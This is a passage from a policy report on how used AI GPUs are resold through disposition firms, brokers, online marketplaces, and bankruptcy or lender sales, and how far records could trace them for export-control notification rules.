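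Last, the ITAD firm pays the owner and provides a closing report. EPOKA supplies a settlement report and an audit trail. exIT supplies chain-of-custody records and pays by wire, check, PayPal or cryptocurrency. If the ITAD firm has bought the GPUs outright, it may settle with the owner before it has found a buyer, in which case the report can't include the buyer's name.

The table also shows who normally holds each document. The entries for bills of lading, invoices and recycling manifests are based on general trade practice, not on a promise by either firm.

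| Step | Main document | GPU serial numbers? | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Asset list | Optional; may cover only the server | Owner and ITAD firm |
| Quote | Priced offer | Not needed | Owner and ITAD firm |
| Removal | List made at the racks | Usually | ITAD firm, often the owner |
| Transport | Bill of lading, custody form | Only if someone attaches the removal list | Carrier, owner and ITAD firm |
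| Erasure | Certificate of erasure or destruction | Often only the drives' numbers | Owner and ITAD firm |
| Testing | Test log and grade | Usually | ITAD firm |
| Resale | Invoice, packing list | If the buyer asks | ITAD firm and buyer |
| Recycling | Manifest | Rarely; often just type and weight | Owner, ITAD firm and recycler |
| Settlement | Settlement report | If the contract requires them | Owner and ITAD firm |

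### Who counts as the seller

In an outright purchase, the ITAD firm becomes the owner of the 32 GPUs at the time set in the contract, commonly at pickup or payment. When the firm resells them, it is the seller in a second sale. Most of what exIT and EPOKA advertise is outright purchase.

Under consignment, the software company still owns the GPUs while they sit in the ITAD firm's warehouse. The ITAD firm finds a buyer and keeps a commission. Legally, this is one sale by the software company, even if the invoice carries the ITAD firm's name and the software company never learns who bought the GPUs.

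In a revenue-share deal, the equipment's owner and the disposition firm split the resale proceeds, but who the seller is depends on the contract's title clause. Some contracts transfer ownership to the firm at pickup and treat the original owner's share as a price that depends on the resale. Others leave ownership with the original owner, which makes the deal a consignment.

A notification rule that required dealers to report their purchases and sales would cover GPUs bought outright twice, once when the dealer buys them and again when it resells them. But it might miss consignments, in which the dealer strictly speaking neither buys nor sells. Requiring every owner who sells to report would cover consignments, but the duty would fall on owners, such as a software company, that may not know where the GPUs went. A rule could avoid both problems by requiring reports from dealers and from anyone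 else who arranges a sale for an owner.

A company that leases servers returns them at the end of the lease, and the leasing company, which owned them throughout, sells them later. A rule triggered by a change of owner would not cover the return, even though the GPUs are now in another company's possession and have probably moved hundreds of miles.

### From global companies to small buyback firms

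Leases matter most at the manufacturers' own refurbishing plants. *Inside HPE Erskine* (Martins, 2026) describes a plant near Glasgow where the server maker HPE handles 8,000 to 9,000 items a day. About 40 local sites supply it and a sister plant in Massachusetts, and 56% of the returned equipment comes from expired leases. HPE says it processed 4.3 million items worldwide in 2025 and that 84% of them were reused or resold in some form. Servers and PCs make up two-thirds of this year's items, but HPE gives no separate figure for GPUs.

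The plant's model is 90% wholesale and 10% certified pre-owned sales, according to Martins. Wholesale buyers are mostly traders, so the first buyer in HPE's records will often intend to resell. However, a manufacturer should be able to check a returning server against its own factory records, which an independent firm can't do.

Iron Mountain, best known for storing paper files, is one of the larger independent firms. Sugue (2026) reports in *Iron Mountain says retired IT assets can fund AI projects* that the company has more than 240,000 customers in 61 countries. Iron Mountain describes its service as tracking, data destruction, resale and recycling, and cites industry benchmarks under which owners recover 10 to 30% of their hardware's original cost. An H100 still sold for more than half its launch price in September 2026, so an owner of H100s has much more reason than an owner of old laptops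 to ask several firms for bids and to check the count afterwards.

At an industry meeting in 2026, Re-Teck executive Linda Li argued that operators should plan a machine's next use before they install it, or risk holding valuable but idle equipment (Vincent, 2026, *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). An owner who followed that advice could keep a list of GPU serial numbers from the first day, instead of leaving the task to whoever removes the machines. Resource Recycling (2026) reports that owners increasingly ask for "serialized tracking" and compliance documents. This is trade-press evidence about a service the trade sells, but it is consistent with the high prices.

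Smaller firms take smaller lots, but some still work internationally. exIT's usual minimum is $2,500 of equipment, which a single A100 can exceed, and it can pay established customers in advance. A customer quoted on its page praises it for taking on projects in Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. EPOKA has offices in Denmark, Singapore and Texas, collects in more than 80 countries and offers to find demand for a customer's equipment "anywhere in the world". A firm like this could collect H100s in one foreign country and sell them in another, which would be a re-export.

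### What R2v3 and e-Stewards require

Many ITAD firms hold one of two voluntary certifications, R2v3 or e-Stewards. R2v3 comes from Sustainable Electronics Recycling International (SERI). SERI's *R2 STANDARD 5-YEAR REVIEW* calls R2 the most widely adopted standard of its kind and describes a formal review due in 2025. e-Stewards comes from the Basel Action Network (BAN), a Seattle environmental group that campaigns against the export of electronic waste.

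An R2v3 firm has to keep detailed records of what arrives, what happens to it in the plant and what leaves, and prepare summaries for its auditors. According to SERI's *Summary reports for tracking throughput*, the outgoing summary must contain at least the recipient's name and location, the type of equipment, the quantity, the date and a shipment number. For the Virginia servers, an entry such as "32 H100 modules" with a Dallas trader's name, a date and a shipment number would meet this requirement.

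Auditors compare two commercial records for each shipment they sample, such as an invoice and a bill of lading. SERI's *Audit Guidance to Inbound and Outbound Transaction Sheets* says that for equipment awaiting erasure, an auditor may be able to trace individual serial numbers "if that was a contracted process". So whether a device can be traced by serial number after it leaves the firm depends largely on what the customer paid for.

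The tracking duty ends once a GPU works and its data has been wiped. SERI's *Summary of R2v3 Requirements* (2021) applies the rules on later recipients to equipment and materials that still need processing. The firm must check each company down the chain and document the flow of these items until "final disposition". Equipment reaches that point when it is "documented as working and sanitized" or when someone has recovered its materials for manufacturing. An H100 that has passed its tests and holds no data has therefore reached final disposition while it is still on the ITAD firm's shelf. The firm records the first buyer, but the standard does not require it to find out what the buyer does next.

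A broken GPU may leave a longer paper trail than a working one, because a firm that sends faulty modules to an outside repair shop has to verify that shop. SERI's *How to Stand Out in the IT World* (2023) adds that the firm must repeat the check every year. But tracking may stop at the first R2v3-certified company, provided the sender registers its chain with SERI.

R2v3 does require proof that imports and exports are legal. A certified firm that ships H100s to Malaysia should have the US license on file, or the reason it needs none. If it sells them to the Dallas trader instead, it has no export to document. The trader is also unlikely to be certified if it deals only in working hardware and never handles it. Brokers are among the natural buyers of these lots, but SERI's *Broker Transaction Sheet Guidance* explains that a firm that brokers only functional devices and unrestricted materials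 can't qualify for certification, because it has no controlled shipments for an auditor to examine.

e-Stewards is somewhat stricter about what counts as reuse. Its definition of electronic waste, quoted in e-Stewards' *Proposed Sanctioned Interpretations for e Stewards IT Disposition Standard 4.1* (2024), includes tested, fully functional equipment if the firm has not affirmed that a market for direct reuse exists. Passing the tests is therefore not enough. For an H100 in 2026, showing that someone wants to use it would hardly be difficult, and a market is in any case not the same thing as a named final user. GSA's *Special Requirements for SIN 562112*, a list from the US government's purchasing agency, describes the standard's downstream accountability as covering toxic materials. The duty therefore probably ends for a working GPU here too, only a little later than under R2v3.

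Both standards grew out of concern about pollution and leaked data, so it makes sense that their requirements end once a machine is wiped and working. That is too early for export control, because smugglers want working machines.

There is also some doubt about how well the audits work. *Following the Smoke* (Basel Action Network, October 2025) announced an investigation of ten US companies that appeared to facilitate the export of electronic waste to developing countries, a trade it estimated at a billion dollars. Basel Action Network (BAN) has since said that such exporters are often certified as responsible recyclers. BAN has an interest here, because it created one certification and criticizes firms that may hold the other. Its investigation also concerned waste, not working GPUs. Still, a certified firm that can misdescribe a container of scrap can do the same with a pallet of accelerators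 worth far more.

### What large cloud companies do with old GPUs

None of the largest cloud companies appears to have published how many retired GPUs it reuses internally, sells or destroys. Scientific American's *Generative AI Is Poised to Worsen the E-Waste Crisis* cites Microsoft's pledge to reach net zero waste by 2030 and Google's to reach net zero emissions by the same year. It says both would probably involve less AI-related waste or more recycling, but neither pledge gives a number of GPUs. The article also discusses a 2024 bill in Congress on AI's environmental effects, which would have created only a voluntary reporting system.

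HPE's 84% figure can't fill the gap because it covers laptops and ordinary servers from business customers, and it combines resale with reuse inside other machines. A cloud company has a strong motive to shred storage drives that held customers' files, but much less to shred a GPU that holds no data and could sell for $20,000. It may well prefer to move the GPU to less demanding work, as Microsoft's long service lives for some Azure GPUs suggest. Companies therefore seem unlikely to routinely destroy working H100s at 2026 prices, though one might do so to keep its custom hardware from competitors.

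A rule that covers only sales would miss internal reuse and destruction. If a cloud company bought 50,000 GPUs and reported selling 20,000, the authority couldn't tell whether the other 30,000 were running, in storage or destroyed. Only a registry that also records destruction could account for them.

### BAN's figures on early retirement

In September 2026 Basel Action Network published *AI E-Waste May be 40 to 60 Times What Has Been Estimated*, the first of four planned papers on waste from AI. The paper projects that by 2030 owners could retire 8.6 to 13.1 million tonnes of electronics a year because of AI, and 395 to 617 million tonnes in total between 2025 and 2050. Its model multiplies planned data-center capacity by the equipment each gigawatt needs and applies a replacement cycle to each category of equipment. It also counts phones, PCs and telecom equipment outside data centers that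 owners may replace early as AI spreads.

In the paper, BAN argues that fast GPU generations and a habit of treating servers as disposable are already cutting the life of AI equipment to between 2.5 and 5 years. Schuman (2026) quotes the passage in *The amount of e-waste caused by AI is underestimated*. BAN also expects changes to superconducting power systems, liquid cooling and new battery chemistries, which could lead to working infrastructure being replaced even sooner. Mishra reports in *AI race could generate 617 million tonnes of e-waste by 2050* that BAN is also concerned about data security and expects some of the discarded equipment to reach countries with weak oversight of recycling.

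The headline tonnages are a poor guide to GPU volumes. Servers, accelerators and racks make up only about 13% of a data center's electrical and mechanical equipment by mass, and most of the rest is for power, cooling, storage and networking. Their share of yearly retirements could differ, because a GPU server wears out or becomes outdated sooner than a cooling plant. BAN says its figure differs from earlier ones mainly because of scope.

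The researcher De Vries-Gao's estimate is a better starting point for GPUs. VU Amsterdam reports that he began with how many AI servers manufacturers can realistically build, and estimated that AI servers will produce 131,000 to 224,800 tonnes of waste in 2030. Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. If that weight were typical, his range would correspond to roughly 8 to 14 million retired accelerators a year, at least as many as Philpot's estimate of future supply. But that count would include chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and everything too broken or too old to sell.

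De Vries-Gao also suspects that the usual assumption of a three-year life is too pessimistic, and the A100 rental contracts that run into 2029 support his view. BAN's range may reflect how soon the first owner wants something newer rather than how long the chip stays useful. Resale depends on the first owner's decision. A GPU retired after three years is waste in BAN's model, but an ITAD firm would treat it as stock to resell. Resource Recycling expects operators to retire GPUs in a rolling series as they upgrade, so the firms should have time to build up their testing lines.

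### How far an investigator could follow the records

exIT advertises an "Ironclad Chain of Custody", running from pickup to final disposition. That may be a fair description, but for a working GPU the chain can be very short.

Suppose one of the 32 modules from Virginia turns up in a smuggler's warehouse two years later with its serial number intact. If each company has kept its records and answers questions, an investigator can trace the module as far as the ITAD firm. Nvidia's records identify the server maker, the server maker's records identify the software company, and the software company's settlement report names the ITAD firm.

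The ITAD firm's test log confirms that the firm handled this module. Its sales invoices may list only "H100 SXM, quantity 8". In that case, if the firm sold H100 modules to five traders that month, any of the five could have bought this one. If the invoices do list serial numbers, they identify the Dallas trader as the buyer, but that trader may have sold the module on within the week. No one has sent a record to a government agency, so the investigator could not have known about the sale until the module was found abroad.

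GPUs sold by ITAD firms are therefore well documented until they leave the firm's facility, but much less well documented afterward. The firm has usually read each GPU's serial number during testing, so including it in a report on the sale would take little extra work. Getting the Dallas trader to report serial numbers for the next sale is harder, because no customer pays him for the paperwork and no auditor visits him.

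## Independent brokers, exchanges and online listings

People in the trade use the word "broker" loosely. A broker may buy H100 modules from a disposition firm, store them in his own warehouse and resell them at a markup, or he may arrange sales for a commission without ever owning a chip. The arrangement determines whose name is on the invoice, and so who could report the sale.

### Dealers, agents and exchanges

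Dealers buy hardware and resell it, so they bear the loss if prices fall or a module turns out to be dead. ServerPartDeals, a US online reseller, is a dealer and says it is "not a broker, aggregator, or pass-through". It buys data-center GPUs from owners, disposition firms and other resellers, arranges pickup worldwide, tests every unit and usually pays within two days of the test. Because it is a party to both the purchase and the resale, its books should show where each GPU came from and who bought it.

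ServerPartDeals also calls itself the last step before end use and says it doesn't sell to other resellers. This is probably sincere, but a web shop can't easily tell what a business customer will do with eight GPUs, and the company doesn't advertise any way of checking.

An agent introduces a seller to a buyer for a fee, but never owns the GPUs and may never see them. The owner invoices the buyer directly, so the agent's only records of the sale are a commission invoice and some emails. The agent usually knows the price and both parties' names, but doesn't have the serial numbers unless someone sends a list of them.

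Many brokers find a buyer first, then buy the lot and resell it the same day, while the pallet goes straight from the original owner's warehouse to the buyer. The broker is legally a dealer for the few hours he owns the lot, but he never handles the machines and has to rely on the original owner's description of what is in them.

An exchange sets the rules under which others trade, without owning the goods. It typically takes requests, collects offers, provides a standard contract and controls when the seller gets paid. It can therefore hold a record of both sides of a sale without being a party to it. An ordinary agent rarely keeps such a record in any organized form.

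### A deal from request to acceptance

Suppose a drug company in Ohio wants 32 H100 modules on four baseboards and knows nobody who sells them. It sends several brokers a request for quotes that lists the model, quantity, condition and delivery date. Some reply with firm offers and others with non-binding indications. A broker who has no stock may forward the request to his own contacts and add a margin to the price they offer.

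The buyer may then ask for proof, such as dated photographs, a list of serial numbers, or a video call in which someone runs nvidia-smi on the machine. The broker may ask for a bank letter showing that the buyer can pay.

Brokers have reason to withhold the full list of serial numbers until the buyer has paid a deposit or signed a non-circumvention agreement, which is a promise not to go around the broker to the broker's source. A rival could use the serial numbers to advertise a lot he has never seen, and a buyer could use them to work out who owns the machines and call the owner directly. Secrecy is therefore a poor sign of smuggling, since an honest broker can have commercial reasons for it.

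A buyer can learn only part of a used GPU's history by inspecting it. The GPU stores counts of memory errors and a record of memory taken out of use, but not its running hours or temperature history. If the previous owner kept monitoring logs, those may include this information, but the buyer can see them only if the owner passes them on.

At $22,000 each, the 32 GPUs cost about $700,000. The buyer does not want to pay before receiving them, and the seller does not want to ship them before being paid. A deposit covers part of the risk. Escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the full price until the buyer accepts the goods, covers more but costs a fee. Stoa describes settlement in private deals as "wire-and-hope", with the details scattered across messages and spreadsheets. Stoa has a commercial interest in that description because it sells an alternative, but two strangers trading by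 email have few better options unless they pay for escrow.

The carrier's papers may name the broker as the sender even if the pallet comes from a warehouse he has never visited. When the servers arrive, the drug company counts the modules, compares serial numbers and runs stress tests before the contract's deadline for complaints. It then accepts the lot, and the seller gets the rest of the money.

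By now the drug company has a good list of what it owns. It knows the broker but may never learn the name of the disposition firm, let alone that of the Virginia software company that first used the chips. The disposition firm knows only the broker, who knows both companies and makes his living by keeping them from dealing with each other directly.

### Several intermediaries for one lot

Each broker knows only some of the potential buyers and sellers, so a batch can pass through several brokers. If the disposition firm wanted $640,000 for the 32 modules and three brokers in a row added 5% each, the drug company would pay about $741,000. ServerPartDeals calls this stacking margins and cites it as a reason for owners to deal with a company that sells to users.

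A chain of three brokers can add fewer than three changes of owner, because brokers who act as agents don't take ownership. If two of the three are agents, ownership passes from the disposition firm to the remaining broker and then to the drug company. A record of owners would leave out the agents, who may be the only people who know why the lot went to this buyer. If all three are dealers, an investigator needs three sets of books, and one missing invoice can prevent the investigator from tracing the lot.

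Intermediaries also make the market look bigger than it is. Edgevana's *GPU Hardware For Purchase* (2026), a public stock list for "qualified buyers", showed 158,272 GPUs in eight lots on May 26. Most of this hardware was new, and 146,160 of the GPUs were in 2,030 Nvidia GB300 racks. Even at $3 million a rack, those would be worth about $6 billion, so Edgevana was almost certainly offering hardware that belonged to others or that a manufacturer had yet to build. The list gives the model, quantity, shipping location and shipping date, but not the owner. The same racks could be on other lists, and an outsider adding up the lists would count them more than once.

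Demand can also be counted more than once. A buyer looking for 1,000 H100s may ask several brokers, who each ask several more. Competing marketplaces sometimes work together to fill a request, so two of them could truthfully include the same request in their figures.

### The authorized channel

New GPUs reach customers by a more orderly route than used ones. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server makers such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro, and others through distributors and resellers. A few big companies, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, handle most of the distribution. They seldom deal with end customers and instead supply many smaller resellers around the world.

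An authorized reseller has a contract with the manufacturer or distributor and risks losing its supply if it breaks the terms. Manufacturers also commonly want to know who the end customer is before discounting a large order. An independent broker has no such contract, so it doesn't face that risk. Once the first customer resells a server, the next buyer usually has no relationship with Nvidia beyond any remaining warranty.

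The same company can be an authorized reseller of new equipment and also sell used equipment. Nodestream, a Houston hardware seller that opened an online marketplace in August 2026, is an authorized reseller for Super Micro, HPE, Dell, Lenovo and TD Synnex. It offers new equipment from them alongside used equipment from other owners, according to a company press release (Nodestream, 2026). An authority therefore couldn't use a list of authorized resellers to determine which sales are of used chips, or which firms stay out of the used market.

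Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip's full paper trail through this network isn't feasible, because it would involve many intermediaries in several jurisdictions. They propose that auditors trace a random sample instead, mainly to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. They consider this check weak on its own, since people can forge documents or hide behind obscure company structures.

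Their conclusion is convincing for an auditor who has to reconstruct a chain of sales afterward. It is a weaker objection to having sellers report each sale when it happens, because each seller then describes only its own transaction and nobody has to track down the records later. Foreign brokers remain a problem either way, because a broker in Dubai who ignores a US reporting rule leaves the same gap as one who refuses to show an auditor his records.

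### Attempts to organize the trade in 2026

In 2026, several companies tried to move GPU sales from private messages to something closer to a market. Compute Exchange, which already sold reserved computing time, opened its marketplace for used and refurbished GPUs on July 17. Organizations submit requests to buy or sell, and the company matches buyers with "qualified suppliers" and helps with sourcing, logistics and the transaction. The company presents itself as neutral between buyers and sellers, according to SiliconANGLE, which does not report how suppliers qualify. Compute Exchange's founders are Don Wilson, who also founded the trading firm DRW, and Suna Said, who runs an AI venture studio.

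In September, Compute Exchange added a tool for browsing the computing capacity that more than 100 providers have available now or will have later (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange adds GPU inventory manager to simplify AI infrastructure purchases*, 2026). Because the tool covers capacity, it doesn't show who is selling used chips.

Stoa runs a more formal process. A buyer describes the hardware in ordinary language or uploads a quote, and an AI model drafts a request for the buyer to correct. Dealers reply with firm prices. When the buyer accepts one, the trade is binding and the hardware's grade and condition are on record. Stoa then dates each step, from confirmation and payment through shipment, delivery, inspection and settlement, and requires evidence along the way. If the company keeps these files, they would be among the better records of used-GPU sales.

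The company accepts only institutions, checks their business documents and meets each one personally. The buyer's money goes into the seller's account at the payment firm Stripe, and the seller can't withdraw it until the buyer has inspected the hardware. This works much like escrow, but the company isn't legally an escrow agent. Sellers certify the test reports they upload, and a seller with no usage history has to say so in the quote.

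Nodestream checks the identity of each business, screens for money laundering and export-control problems, and asks for proof of funds. It also says it validates provenance down to serial numbers. Buyers can pay deposits by bank wire or in cryptocurrency. BetaList's *SourceGPU* describes a similar but smaller venue with vetted suppliers and escrow.

| Venue | Vetting | What it says it records | Payment | Reported trades |
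|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Exchange | "Qualified" suppliers, no criteria given | Requests and matches | Helps with the transaction | None, only the size of requests |
| Stoa | Business checks and a meeting | Request, quote, condition and each settlement step | Seller waits until the buyer has inspected | None, only the value of requests |
| Nodestream | Business, money-laundering, export-control and funds checks | Provenance by serial number | Deposit by wire or cryptocurrency | $330 million in hardware deals |
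| SourceGPU | "Vetted" suppliers | No details given | Escrow | None |

Only Nodestream gives a figure for completed deals, $330 million, and it is hard to interpret. It covers sales of all kinds of hardware by the brokerage desk that the marketplace grew out of, and it has no dates. Nodestream is a division of Blockware, which has deployed more than 400,000 machines since 2017, probably in large part for Bitcoin mining. If all the sales had been H100s at $22,000 each, the desk would have sold 15,000 of them, but the true number is probably much smaller.

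Stoa's operators have cited about $300 million in requests but have not said how much became sales. They point out that a deal can take weeks, which is fair for a young marketplace, but without sales figures outsiders cannot tell whether these venues handle 10% of the trade or 1%. Stoa also shows savings over private deals on its front page, though it labels the numbers as illustrative.

Business checks can establish that a company exists, who controls it and whether it can pay, but not where the GPUs will be in a year. Stoa's target customers include brokers, dealers, liquidators and investment funds, so a verified buyer may well be planning to resell. A fraudster can also pass every check, make several honest purchases and misuse the trust later.

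For now, Stoa's marketplace handles only trades inside the United States, and the company's brokerage desk handles international ones. The marketplace's records therefore cover only domestic sales, for which export law requires no filing. These records could be useful to investigators, but the government would have to ask for them, and other participants can't see them.

Nodestream also plans to sell GPUs that are already installed in data centers, starting by the end of 2027. A buyer could take over a running cluster without unplugging or moving it, so the sale would involve no carrier or customs paperwork. A notification rule would cover such a sale only if a change of owner alone triggered a report.

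### The 9,600-GPU listing on eBay

In late October 2026, Core 4 Solutions, a hardware reseller in Minnesota, offered a used AI cluster of 300 racks on eBay for $59.7 million. Tom's Hardware reported the listing on October 28 in *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*.

Core 4 Solutions' eBay listing describes a cluster of 9,600 A100 GPUs in the 40 GB module version. Each rack holds four computing servers, with eight GPUs each, and three management servers. The configuration matches Nvidia's documentation for its DGX A100 server, according to Hunt (2026), in *Core 4 Solutions Lists $59.7 Million Ebay Core 4 Solutions Ai Cluster*, but nobody has independently checked that the hardware is as described.

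The asking price comes to about $6,220 per GPU, which includes 4,200 AMD processors, about 1.4 petabytes of memory, the racks and the network cards. ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026) roughly estimates that, sold separately, the GPUs would fetch $24 million, the processors $3 million and the memory $1.1 million. Subtracting the processors and memory from the asking price leaves about $5,800 per GPU, including the racks and networking.

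ServerNews considers the price justified, though the parts it valued add up to only $28.1 million. The remaining equipment would have to be worth over $100,000 a rack to make up the difference, which seems a lot for cooling, power supplies and network cards from around 2020. But ServerNews also valued each A100 at just $2,500, the price a forum user gave for a loose module that very few people can plug in. At the $7,800 that Philpot found for a refurbished 40 GB A100, the GPUs alone would come to $75 million. Core 4's price falls in the wide gap between scrap-like and refurbished prices, and it is probably a starting point for negotiation, since the listing invites offers.

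The previous owner isn't publicly known. Hunt calls the system decommissioned but doesn't say by whom. It is also unclear whether Core 4 had bought the cluster, was selling it on consignment or had only an option to buy it once a customer appeared. Holding $60 million of stock would be a big risk for a regional reseller, so consignment or an option seems plausible. Core 4 regularly deals in such equipment. A Core 4 Solutions catalogue page offers another used cluster, with 240 80 GB A100s in three liquid-cooled racks.

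HardverFokusz.hu's *AI szuperszámítógépet árulnak az eBay-en* (2026) counted 11 people following the listing on October 28. Following a listing is free, and after a week of amused press coverage many of them were presumably just curious. PCWPlus' *Közel 20 milliárd forintért vehetsz magadnak 10 ezer Nvidia chipet* described the listing as still on offer three days later, and no sale had been publicly reported by December 5.

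There must be few serious buyers, because the 1,200 computing servers would need almost 8 megawatts before cooling, based on Nvidia's stated maximum of 6.5 kilowatts for a DGX A100. Core 4 might do better to sell the racks separately, at roughly $199,000 each if it kept the same price.

The listing is good evidence that a company can publicly offer thousands of export-controlled GPUs inside the United States without anyone having to tell the government. It is also some evidence that owners are beginning to retire large A100 fleets. No buyer has confirmed the asking price, and one cluster is little evidence of how many others are for sale.

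### Small sellers

At the other end of the market, a researcher sells a single card left over from a project, or a start-up sells one server. Some use eBay and others use hobbyist forums, where sellers often prove possession with a photo of the card next to a handwritten name and date. This is a simpler version of the proof that a broker's customer asks for. The only lasting record may be a forum post, a payment and a parcel number.

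In a Reddit thread that IntuitionLabs cites, a hobbyist asks what 40 GB A100s are worth, and a reply refers to eBay. Small sellers may therefore be copying each other's asking prices, with few confirmed sales to check them against.

eBay itself knows much more than the public does, since it has the account details of both parties, the payment and normally the delivery address. But US tax law requires a marketplace to report a seller's receipts to the federal tax authority only if they exceed $20,000 from more than 200 transactions in a year. A laboratory that sells four A100s won't reach that number of transactions, and the tax form gives totals without saying what the seller sold.

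Public laboratories sometimes leave a better record of their sales because they have to sell surplus equipment openly. In 2024 the US government auctioned Cheyenne, a retired research supercomputer of 30 racks that had no GPUs. Tom's Hardware reported a winning bid of $480,085 and estimated that this was about 2% of the machine's original cost. When a university group trades an old GPU server to a dealer for credit on a new one, the public can't look up the price.

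### How a public offer becomes a private sale

An online listing can work as an advertisement even if nobody buys through it. In *Core 4 Hardware Deals* (2024), a forum post offering servers and drives, a Core 4 salesperson says that much of the company's stock is on eBay but that customers who get in touch can often have it for less. The $50 overnight delivery of 300 racks also suggests that nobody expected a buyer to complete this order through the website.

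A serious buyer would want to talk to Core 4 anyway, because it would have to send engineers to inspect the racks, arrange dozens of trucks and negotiate who pays for dead modules. Selling directly would also save both sides the marketplace's fee. Even a 2% fee on $59.7 million would be about $1.2 million. eBay forbids its users to arrange sales outside the site, but that rule is hard to enforce when two companies can contact each other directly.

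Buyers and sellers on organized exchanges are also tempted to bypass the intermediary, and Stoa uses non-circumvention terms to discourage this. Such terms protect the exchange's income. They may also keep a deal in its records, but only if the parties comply or the exchange discovers the breach.

Some buyers prefer to stay anonymous. An AI company may not want competitors to know that it is expanding with old chips, and a cloud company may not want customers to know what they are renting. Outsiders may learn little even from a completed eBay sale, because the site doesn't publish the buyer's identity and can hide the final price if the seller accepted a lower offer.

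If Core 4's listing disappears, outsiders won't know whether one company bought the whole cluster, 300 companies each bought a rack, or the owner decided not to sell and started using the machines again.

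## Failed companies, their lenders and crypto miners

When a company runs out of money, someone other than the original buyer often sells its GPUs. The seller may be a trustee, a lender or a hired liquidator, who sometimes has little idea what is inside the servers. Such sales may become more common. *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports Musk's prediction that many neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs, won't survive because lenders are becoming more reluctant to lend. Musk's SpaceX competes with these companies for chips, so his forecast isn't neutral.

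A failing AI company may have no GPUs to sell. Character.AI, which runs a chatbot service, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, to pursue "value-maximizing transactions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). A company like this may rent all its computing, in which case it could sell its software and name but no hardware. Faisal's *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (2026) describes how even healthy companies resell rented computing time they can't use, including a startup that earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. The chips don't change owner or location in these deals, so a notification rule for hardware would not apply.

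### Five routes to a sale

Suppose a California startup owns 128 H100 GPUs in 16 servers. At $22,000 per GPU, the GPUs are worth about $2.8 million, and the startup owes $2 million to a lender with a claim on them. The table shows how the GPUs could be sold under US law.

| Route | Who signs as seller | What becomes public | GPU serial numbers | Who can answer for a missing report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
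| Informal sale before closure | A founder or director | Usually nothing | On the invoice, if the buyer asks | The company, until it closes; a Delaware company can still face lawsuits for three years |
| Court-supervised sale (Chapter 11) | The company, with the court's approval | Terms, buyer and usually price | Possibly in a list attached to the contract | The company or a trust that takes over its remaining affairs |
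| Liquidation (Chapter 7) | The trustee | Notice of the sale, then usually the buyer and price | Only if the trustee or auctioneer lists them | The trustee, until the court closes the case |
| Assignment for the benefit of creditors | The assignee | Depends on the state; sometimes only a notice to creditors | Only if the assignee lists them | The assignee, while it still exists |
| Seizure and sale by a lender | The lender | A notice if there is a public auction, otherwise usually nothing | Perhaps in the loan file | The lender, which normally stays in business |

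The quickest option is to sell the GPUs before the company closes. A founder emails a few dealers, accepts an offer and signs the invoice. The lender has to consent, because otherwise its claim normally follows the GPUs to the buyer. A careful buyer therefore searches the state's public register of secured loans. Each entry names the borrower and the lender, but it may describe the collateral only as "all assets", which doesn't identify particular GPUs.

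An informal sale can come to light if the startup files for bankruptcy within two years, because it must then list property it transferred outside its ordinary business during that time. A trustee can try to recover GPUs the founders sold too cheaply, perhaps to a friend's company. A startup that pays its debts and dissolves never has to make this list.

In a Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the managers usually stay in charge but need the court's approval for any sale outside the ordinary course of business. The bankrupt crypto miner NFN8 applied in February 2026 to hire a specialist broker, according to Chapter11Cases' *NFN8 Group Seeks Court Approval for Bidding Procedures*. It proposed either a negotiated sale or an auction. The auction might open with a "stalking horse" bid, an offer arranged in advance to set a minimum price. Under the usual terms, as shown in a U.S. Bankruptcy Court document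 (2026) from another company's case, the debtor conducts the sale and the buyer receives the assets free of earlier lenders' claims.

Court papers may still not fully show what the buyer receives. When a court approved the sale of the miner Poolin's Texas sites in October 2026, the parties kept the right to amend their contracts without further court approval, provided the change did no material harm to the bankrupt companies' estates (Bondoro's *Poolin Technology PTE. Ltd*). An equipment list attached to such a contract could be out of date by the time the buyer takes delivery.

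In a Chapter 7 case, the company stops operating and a trustee sells what is left, often through an auctioneer or a disposition firm. Federal bankruptcy rules require a statement of the property sold, the buyer and the price, unless preparing one is impracticable. For a bulk sale, a single total price is enough. The statement could therefore list the startup's 128 GPUs and its office laptops together as "computer equipment".

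Trustees can describe assets much more exactly when they have a reason to. In a Connecticut Chapter 11 case, the trustee listed each patent and patent application by number, title and seller (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Connecticut, *Notice of Bid Procedures, Auction, Hearing and Deadlines*, 2026). Buyers need a patent's number to record the transfer at the patent office. GPU buyers have no comparable office to notify, but a chip registry would create one, and trustees would probably then start listing serial numbers.

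An assignment for the benefit of creditors is a state-law alternative to bankruptcy. A startup transfers everything it owns to an assignee, usually a firm that specializes in closing companies, and the assignee sells the assets and pays the creditors. Delaware's courts supervise this process, but California's generally do not, so a sale there may leave no court file. The GPUs change owner twice, first from the startup to the assignee and then to the buyer. A rule covering every change of owner would require two reports unless it made an exception.

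The assignee may be a company created for one case. For example, a notice on DailyDAC, a website that carries announcements of distressed sales, lists "PV3 (an Abc), LLC" as the assignee of the failed technology company Pivot3. If an authority noticed a missing report three years after such a sale, the assignee might no longer exist, and the authority would then have to question the firm that set it up.

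### When the lender sells

Runway Growth Finance put Pivot3's assets up for auction in December 2023 at a law office in Palo Alto. It was acting for the lenders under a 2019 loan, not for the assignee. The two routes can overlap because a lender's claim on the equipment survives the assignment. The notice described the lot as substantially all of the companies' assets, including intellectual property, so an investigator would learn very little from it about individual machines.

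Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with small variations, lets lenders take and sell collateral after a default. They don't need a court's permission as long as they can take the collateral peacefully and every aspect of the sale is "commercially reasonable". The law firm Fredrikson estimates that the process typically takes 30 to 40 days.

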